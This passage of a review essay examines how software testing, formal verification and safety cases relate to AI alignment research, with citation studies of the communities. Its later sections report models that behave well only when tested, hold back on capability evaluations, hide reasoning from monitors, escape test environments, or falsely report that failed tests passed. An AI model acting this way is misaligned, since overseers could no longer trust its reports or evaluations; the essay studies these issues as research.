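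The methods' influence on alignment research is harder to see. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Kohli, describes his work alongside that of other DeepMind researchers who were studying agents' incentives, side effects and how to model rewards. *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety*, an item in an alignment newsletter, gives a reason for the distance between the two fields. Traffic light mistakes can also do great harm, but engineers can probably write down what traffic lights must never do, whereas nobody can do this for advanced AI. The item treats this as a difference in kind. Kohli recognised the problem and named learning specifications as an important research area, but he apparently saw less of a break from earlier engineering.

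### Compact proofs

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm a network has learned, but they often can't tell how good their explanations are. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proposes using proofs to measure this. Someone who understands how a model works should be able to prove that it performs well without checking every input.

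"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tests its approach on tiny transformers that receive a few numbers and must output the largest. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, about 99.9%, and requires no understanding of how it works.

A shorter proof uses the model's mechanism. The model's single attention head attends mostly to the larger numbers and copies what it attends to, so the model errs when smaller numbers together draw too much attention away from the largest. For a given largest number and a given last number, which plays a special role in attention, the proof shows that the worst case occurs when the remaining distractors are all the same. Only inputs with at most three different numbers therefore need checking, which leaves at most $64^3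 = 262{,}144$ combinations. This proves an accuracy of over 95%. Still shorter proofs replace the model's weight tables with simpler approximations, and one of these guarantees only a little over 80%.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on models from 151 random training runs, and varied how many numbers the models received. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and among proofs of similar length, more faithful explanations gave better bounds. The approach therefore gives interpretability researchers a measure they lack, one on which a wrong explanation can't easily score well.

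The problem is that the explanation leaves out small irregularities in the trained network's weights, which follow no pattern anyone can describe briefly. A proof has to assume that they all push in the worst direction, and these assumptions add up over several steps, much as the gaps do in bound propagation.

Two later papers extended the idea to other small models. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a network that adds numbers on a clock face and found that one layer approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing one rectangle under the curve. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained networks to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their explanation gave a proof that ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Explanations from earlier papers gave no useful guarantee, which suggests the method can distinguish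 better explanations from worse ones. But a language model has far too many possible inputs for a threefold speedup to matter.

Gross has since worked on other verification projects. One is SFBench, a project with the organisations Theorem and Redwood Research that ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists among 15 small grants.

### Software testers try o3-mini

In these cases, AI researchers mostly borrowed from formal methods. Software testing researchers had more direct contact with a leading developer in early 2025, when OpenAI gave outside groups early access to its model o3-mini. One group, from Mondragon University and the University of Seville in Spain, reported its results in *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025).

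Their tool, ASTRAL, uses a language model to write prompts that a safe model should refuse or answer carefully. To avoid 10,000 versions of the same question, it applies a coverage criterion to the inputs. It combines 14 categories of danger, such as terrorism or child abuse, with six writing styles, such as slang or misspelling, and five techniques of persuasion, such as citing an expert. That gives

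$$14 \times 6 \times 5 = 420$$

combinations, and the tool covers them evenly. It also searches recent news, so that the prompts mention events the model's developers may not have prepared for. Unlike neuron coverage, this criterion tells the tester in plain words which kind of test is missing.

The group ran 10,080 prompts, an average of 24 per combination. Another language model acted as the test oracle and sorted the answers into safe and unsafe. People then read the flagged answers and confirmed 87 as unsafe, about 0.9% of all answers.

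That number probably undercounts the failures, because people didn't check the thousands of answers that the language model had classified as safe. It also partly reflects OpenAI's interface, which blocked some prompts before o3-mini could answer. In a second comparison on 1,260 prompts, the group judged 1.2% of o3-mini's answers unsafe and 12% of those from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. The gap is too large for judging errors alone to explain, but the same blocking may account for part of it.

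The method adapts standard testing ideas to the problem and revealed specific failures that OpenAI could examine before release. It tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests, which is easier to observe than what the model is trying to do. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would pass. Consistency checks have the same weakness, though they don't need a judge to decide which answers are unsafe.

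### Safety cases and their parts

Testing and proof both produce evidence, but someone still has to decide whether it is enough. Safety engineers usually use a *safety case* for this. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) defines a safety case as a comprehensive and defensible justification that a system is safe for a given use in a defined environment.

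The practice spread through British industry after serious accidents. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended that every operator be required to convince the regulator that its platform was safe, instead of merely following a list of rules. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (Odu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes similar arguments in medicine, cars and aerospace. The broader term is *assurance case*, which also covers properties such as security.

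The table shows the parts, using a made-up example of a camera network on a campus shuttle bus.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The network is safe enough for the shuttle |
| Context | Daylight, dry roads, at most 20 km/h |
| Sub-claim | It misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000 |
| Evidence | Test results, robustness proofs, records of supervised driving |
| Argument | Why the evidence supports the sub-claim, and the sub-claims the top claim |
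| Assumption | People on campus look like the people in the tests |

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with the top claim at the root and the evidence at the leaves. The tree makes unsupported claims easier to spot.

### Safety cases for trained networks

A proof of local robustness supports one of the lowest-level claims in a safety case. Zhao and colleagues stress that it can't justify the top-level claim by itself, and they propose a way to combine it with operating experience. They measure reliability by the probability that the network fails on a random input from normal use.

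Suppose the requirement is a failure probability of at most $p$. Before deployment, proofs and good development practice give the assessor some confidence $\theta$ that the true probability is no higher than a stricter value $\epsilon$. The assessor claims to know nothing else, so the method assumes the least favourable prior beliefs that fit. After $n$ inputs without a failure, the confidence that the network meets the requirement is then at least

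$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

If $p$ is one in 10,000, $\epsilon$ is one in 100,000 and $\theta$ is 50%, the confidence is 71% after 10,000 inputs without a failure and 99% after 50,000. This assumes that the inputs are independent and that normal use never changes. The 50% also needs justification, and nobody has a reliable rule for deriving such a number from robustness proofs.

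More detailed guidance followed. In 2021 Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for building a safety case for a learned component. It has six stages:

1. define the component's role in the system;
2. set its safety requirements;
3. collect suitable data;
4. train the model;
5. verify it;
6. deploy it.

Each stage of AMLAS comes with a template for the part of the argument it should support. AMLAS assumes that engineers have already worked out what could go wrong in the whole system and what the component must do about it. This assumption suits a pedestrian detector but fits a general-purpose chatbot poorly, because the chatbot's developers don't know what system it will be part of.

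Aviation regulators have moved in the same direction. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance for machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, leaving more autonomous systems for later. Developers who follow it provide *learning assurance*, which is evidence about the data, training and trained model. This evidence replaces tracing each line of code to a requirement. In a 2023 study, the agency and Collins Aerospace explored formal methods on a network that estimates the remaining useful life of an aircraft part. Like the ACAS Xu networks, this network has a narrow task and inputs with a physical meaning.

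### Safety cases for frontier AI

Alignment researchers and government institutes took up safety cases in 2024. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) described several kinds of argument that a developer could make. These include arguing that the system isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, or that it is capable but trustworthy. Another kind relies on the judgement of AI advisers that people have good reason to trust.

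The same year, Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, began a research programme on safety cases, and Goemans, Buhl and colleagues published a template for one about cyberattacks. The template starts with the claim that a model won't meaningfully help attackers, lists the ways it might, chooses a test task for each, and uses the model's failure on those tasks as evidence. Anthropic published sketches of safety-case components for more dangerous future models, and Google DeepMind included safety cases in its Frontier Safety Framework. In 2025 Anthropic released a long argument that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low risk of sabotage, which is a safety case in most respects.

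Arguments from inability are the easiest to make, but they will stop holding as models improve. Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence also applies to them. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers prompted the model poorly or that it held back. There is even less evidence for arguments from trustworthiness. A proof of the right property would help, but nobody knows how to state that property, let alone prove that a large model has it.

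Safety engineers also criticise safety cases for reasons that don't depend on AI. A British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the danger that destroyed it. The engineer Nancy Leveson argues that this risk is general, because someone asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would rather have analysts try to show that it is unsafe. Making the argument more formal may not fix this. Odu and colleagues cite a survey by Graydon of 20 proposals for formalising assurance arguments, most of which contained only speculation about the benefits.

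AI developers have the same incentive to reach a favourable conclusion, and usually a deadline. Independent review helps, but reviewers of a new oil platform can also compare it with decades of records from similar platforms. A new language model may have abilities that no earlier model had, and people start using it in new ways as soon as it is released. Zhao and colleagues had to assume that normal use of a camera network never changes, and that assumption is much harder to defend for a language model.

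## How separate the communities are, and why

The projects that combined testing or verification with alignment research show that contact happened, but not how common it was. Contact between research communities can be measured by counting shared authors, citations of each other's work, or shared venues, funders and methods. The only direct count for software engineering and alignment research covers citations in one direction, up to March 2023.

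| Kind of interaction | Evidence for this pair | Evidence for similar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared authors | single cases, such as the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal | AI safety and AI ethics, 2020–25 |
| Citations | software engineering papers that cite work on long-term AI safety, 2012–23 | clusters of papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning |
| Venues | the same count, split by type of venue | testing papers from software engineering and machine learning |
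| Funders | single grants and programmes | no known count |
| Methods used by both | single cases, such as metamorphic testing and safety cases | verification, which machine learning researchers took up |

### Citations from software engineering

The count comes from Gros, Devanbu and Yu (2023), *AI Safety Subproblems for Software Engineering Researchers*. They chose 44 founding works on the safety of highly capable AI, drawing on the reference lists of several surveys, then searched a large database for papers that cite at least one of them. The table's last column is calculated from their counts.

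| Venues | Papers | Papers citing a founding work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning conferences | 24,731 | 225 | 0.91% |
| General AI conferences | 17,906 | 87 | 0.49% |
| Language processing conferences | 15,561 | 40 | 0.26% |
| Computer vision conferences | 21,192 | 17 | 0.08% |
| Software engineering journals | 6,082 | 5 | 0.08% |
| Software engineering conferences | 7,744 | 4 | 0.05% |
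| Programming language conferences | 1,550 | 0 | 0% |

A paper at a machine learning conference was about 18 times as likely to cite one of these works as a paper at a software engineering conference. The true gap is slightly larger, because one of the four papers counted as software engineering conference papers appeared in a journal with a similar name. Most of the software engineering papers that cited these works were about making AI systems robust, including one on testing neural networks and one on verifying them.

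The comparison is a little unfair, because most software engineering papers in those years had nothing to do with AI. Gros and colleagues estimate that 4% of papers at the main conferences mentioned AI in 2012 and 33% in 2022. If the share over the whole period was between a tenth and a fifth, then 0.3% to 0.5% of the AI papers cited a founding work. That is still low, at roughly a quarter to a half of the machine learning rate, but the gap is much smaller than a factor of 18.

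Computer vision researchers, who work with neural networks every day, cited the founding works almost as rarely as software engineers did. The count shows that software engineers paid little attention to long-term AI safety before 2023, but it doesn't show that they were unusual, since most of computer science paid little attention to it too.

The count is even weaker evidence about formal methods. It leaves out CAV and TACAS, the main conferences of that community. The programming language conferences publish some work on verification, but the absence of citing papers among their 1,550 is hard to interpret, because even at the software engineering rate one would expect fewer than one. Gros and colleagues also didn't count citations in the other direction, from alignment research to software engineering. They point out that a paper can be motivated by safety without citing any of the 44 works,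 and they conclude only that the two communities probably shared few ideas.

### Measurements of other communities

In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map of science that groups papers by their citations to look for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns what people want instead of receiving a fixed goal. They found eight clusters with 15,197 papers. One cluster, with 781 papers, was mostly about testing and verifying machine learning systems. It was separate from the three reward-learning clusters and from a further cluster of 1,268 papers on AI risks and the future of AI. That further cluster included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned general worries about AI into technical research problems.

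This is weaker evidence of separation than it looks, because Toner and Acharya don't report how often papers in one cluster cite papers in another. Their largest cluster, 4,406 papers, nearly all on adversarial examples, was also separate from the testing cluster, although testers use adversarial examples constantly. The reward-learning clusters are a poor substitute for alignment research, because much of the work in them aimed to make robots respond better to their users. The clusters also come from the map as it was before it changed in August 2021.

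*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured the separation between a different pair of communities, AI safety and AI ethics. It examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. If the two groups were the same size and chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%. Contact between the groups also depended on very few people, with 5% of the papers providing more than 85% of the connections.

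None of the 12 conferences is a software engineering venue, so the 83% figure doesn't cover software testers. The method would suit them well, though. Roytburg and Miller preferred co-authorship to citations because people who write a paper together have worked on the same problem, whereas a citation can mean many things. Applying their method to software testing and verification would require adding ICSE, FSE, ISSTA, ASE, CAV and TACAS to the data.

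Most maps of the field leave out software engineering venues. *Whose Safety?* (2026), for example, covers 69,290 papers from ten machine learning, language processing and ethics conferences. These conferences are a sensible choice for finding technical safety work, most of which appears at the machine learning and language processing ones, but they can't be used to find links to software engineering.

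There is better evidence of overlap between software testing and machine learning. *Test Optimization in DNN Testing*, a survey of ways to test networks with fewer labels, drew on 43 papers from software engineering, 32 from machine learning and 15 from elsewhere. *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?* (Askarpour et al., 2021) found 140 papers on machine learning and safety, spread over safety engineering, software engineering and machine learning venues. These counts show that several communities worked on the same subjects, but not whether they read each other's work. Most machine learning research also isn't alignment research.

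### Where AI safety begins

Some researchers would say the communities are not separate. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, nearly all peer-reviewed, and sorted them by the risks they addressed. They found that the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, and they conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of the safety work engineers have always done. On that view, the people who built DeepXplore and Reluplex were AI safety researchers from the start.

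This result is partly due to the search method. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for AI papers containing a word that began with "safe", "robust" or "align", so they were bound to find many robustness papers, although the reviewers then removed papers that had no safety motive. The search also excluded LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where alignment researchers publish a lot of their work.

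Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* has nearly the opposite scope. It includes only technical work intended to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects, and its compilers went through every post on the Alignment Forum. A proof about a collision-avoidance network fits the first definition but not this one, regardless of what its authors have read. Any figure for how separate the communities are will therefore depend heavily on the definition used.

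The boundary between the communities has also moved. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) listed eight general surveys of the field, including the survey of machine learning testing by Zhang, Harman and colleagues alongside *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the research priorities by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark. They also wanted to count papers on verifiability, but couldn't find search terms that returned mostly relevant papers.

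### Contact since the count

Three papers from 2026 cite work from the other community. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) cites the Reluplex paper as an example of the severe tests that safety claims should have to pass. The reference list of *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software engineering with AI agents, includes both *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and a 2015 survey of the oracle problem. But these papers deal with both subjects, so citations to both are expected, and three examples are too few to show how common such citations are.

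The third paper goes furthest. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, take a topic from alignment research, whether models report honestly, and treat it as a software quality requirement. They define an *honesty bug* as a claim that conflicts with the model's own judgement at the time, in a situation that calls for faithful reporting. Let $F(x) = 1$ if situation $x$ calls for it. For a statement $p$, let $S(j_p, p)$ be 1 if the model judges $p$ to be true and 0 if it judges it to be false, and let $S(y, p)$ describe in the same way what its output $y$ claims. There is an honesty bug if

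$$F(x) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \exists p:\; S(j_p, p) \ne S(y, p).$$

Suppose an agent runs a set of tests and one fails. The agent notes the failure in its recorded reasoning but reports that all the tests passed. This is an honesty bug, because the agent judged the statement false (0) but claimed it was true (1). Without a record of the reasoning, the report is still false, but the tester can't tell whether the agent lied or made a mistake, so Xiao and colleagues would call the result inconclusive.

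This is a harder version of the oracle problem, because the tester needs to know what the model thought as well as what was true. One suggestion is to read the model's reasoning or ask it follow-up questions, but the reasoning may be incomplete and the answers may reflect a later change of mind. Metamorphic testing can help find suspicious cases, for example by adding pressure to a question and checking whether the model's claim changes, but the model may have honestly changed its judgement.

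The paper builds openly on alignment research, including tests of whether agents conceal what they do. It also warns developers not to directly penalize a model in training for the reasoning they monitor to catch misbehavior, since the model may learn to hide that reasoning, a risk OpenAI researchers had studied in 2025. Its main addition from software engineering is a routine of reproducing a failure, finding which component caused it, and testing again after every update. So far this is a proposal without experiments.

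### Why they grew apart

One common explanation is that the two groups study different systems. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) argues that software safety engineering relies on an explicitly programmed control structure, which a trained network lacks. This difference is a good reason not to rely on code coverage, but researchers designed neuron coverage, network verification and network repair for systems without one.

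A better version of this explanation is that testers and verifiers mostly studied small classifiers, while alignment researchers worried about general agents. The citation rates fit this fairly well, since language processing researchers cited the founding works about three times as often as computer vision researchers did. But testers now also work on language models and agents, so if that difference was the main cause, the communities should be getting closer. The paper on honesty testing suggests that they may be.

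The communities also worry about different failures. A tester normally assumes that the program won't change its behaviour in order to pass. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that an AI agent, unlike ordinary software, can redesign its strategy within a single test run to get a better score, and may even escape the test environment. Navaie adds that high-reliability engineering fields, such as aviation and nuclear power, have largely not had to deal with systems that may hide unsafe behaviour from their examiners.

 

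This difference is probably the best technical reason why testing methods can't simply carry over to alignment. It doesn't fully explain the lack of contact, though, because engineers have some experience with deceptive systems. Security researchers study malware that behaves well while someone is watching, and Szász and colleagues built networks that pass verification and then fail.

The lack of specifications better explains why machine learning safety is separate from formal methods than why it is separate from testing. Verification requires a formal property to check, but testers could use metamorphic relations instead.

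Software engineering researchers are clearly interested in AI, but mostly as a tool for their field's existing problems. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (Saghi, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay, 2026) examined 4,790 papers from ICSE, FSE and ASE, and found that AI featured in more than half of those from 2025. Of the AI papers, 95.7% applied AI to a task or evaluated and supported its use, while 4.3% questioned the approach or developed alternatives. Of the AI papers published since 2023, 92.6% addressed problems the field already had. This suggests researchers have an incentive to stay with familiar problems. A better bug-fixing tool fits into an existing line of papers with existing benchmarks, while researchers who study whether models conceal their failures first have to argue that their work belongs at the conference.

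These figures are only indirect evidence. A paper that tests a model's safety could count as evaluating AI, so the 4.3% doesn't measure safety research. A language model assigned the labels from titles and abstracts. When two people sorted 88 of the papers by the same scheme, they disagreed on 12, which is a lot when estimating a category this small.

The communities' aims also conflict. Many software engineering researchers want AI to write more correct code. Gros and colleagues argue that this doesn't necessarily make the world safer, because the same progress can lead to dangerously capable systems. They also describe a taboo against seriously discussing superintelligence at software engineering venues.

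Alignment researchers' publishing habits probably made contact between the communities harder. About half of the works citing the 44 founding works were preprints or had no identified category. Juric and colleagues warned in 2020 that publishing in blog posts and comments makes ideas harder to share and easier to reinvent. This matters less now that much alignment research appears at machine learning conferences.

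All these explanations predict few citations before 2023, so the existing count can't be used to tell them apart, but a new count could. If the difference in systems was the main cause, citations should have risen as testers moved to language models. If forums were the main obstacle, software engineers should cite alignment papers from conferences much more often than equally well-known forum posts.

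### What the separation costs

*Alignment Gaps*, an essay by a researcher at Ericsson, argues that alignment researchers often overlook relevant academic work and so risk reinventing it. One example is debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue and a human judges. The original paper didn't mention about two decades of research on formal argument between software agents, which other researchers later used to formalise the method. The essay also says that people who study the inner workings of networks should know about formal verification, which can prove facts about those networks.

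A commenter replied that this was sometimes like asking why a paper on human psychology didn't cite one on mice. The essay's author answered that a quick search would be enough, after which researchers could use the older work or explain why it doesn't apply. That request is modest, but the essay is too optimistic when it says verification tools can check networks with hundreds of millions of parameters in seconds. Whether they can depends heavily on the property being checked.

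The evidence on the methods themselves suggests that the separation has done little harm to alignment research. Neuron coverage mostly failed independent tests, and verifiers still struggle with small transformers. Useful ideas also reached alignment researchers through machine learning, as metamorphic testing did with the consistency checks for superhuman models.

But the communities also seem to have duplicated work. Network repair and model editing probably began separately, yet they ended up with nearly the same measures of success. Alignment researchers have also run into the coverage problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's alignment agenda, considers the argument that a system is safe because its training rewarded the right goal. One difficulty it names is that nobody knows how to show "sufficient coverage" of the situations the system may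 meet after release. Software testers can't solve this, but their experience suggests that describing the inputs is more useful than counting neurons.

The problems software testing researchers ran into may be more useful to alignment researchers than their tools. When image generators were used to search for failures, human judges confirmed only a minority of the apparent failures. Anyone who has a language model write thousands of test scenarios should expect a similar problem, since some scenarios will be incoherent or have no clearly wrong answer.

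Independent checking may be another habit worth borrowing. Navaie compared ten alignment papers with norms drawn partly from safety engineering. Nine discussed their limitations in substance and four reported worst-case or adversarial results, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. With a sample of ten, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 27.8%, and only one person coded the papers. The test is also hard for new papers to pass, because other researchers can rarely replicate a result before it is published. Navaie didn't apply the test to software engineering papers, so the pilot can't show that engineers do better. But software engineering researchers have published several independent tests of neuron coverage and network repair, and the results changed what it is reasonable to believe about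 both.
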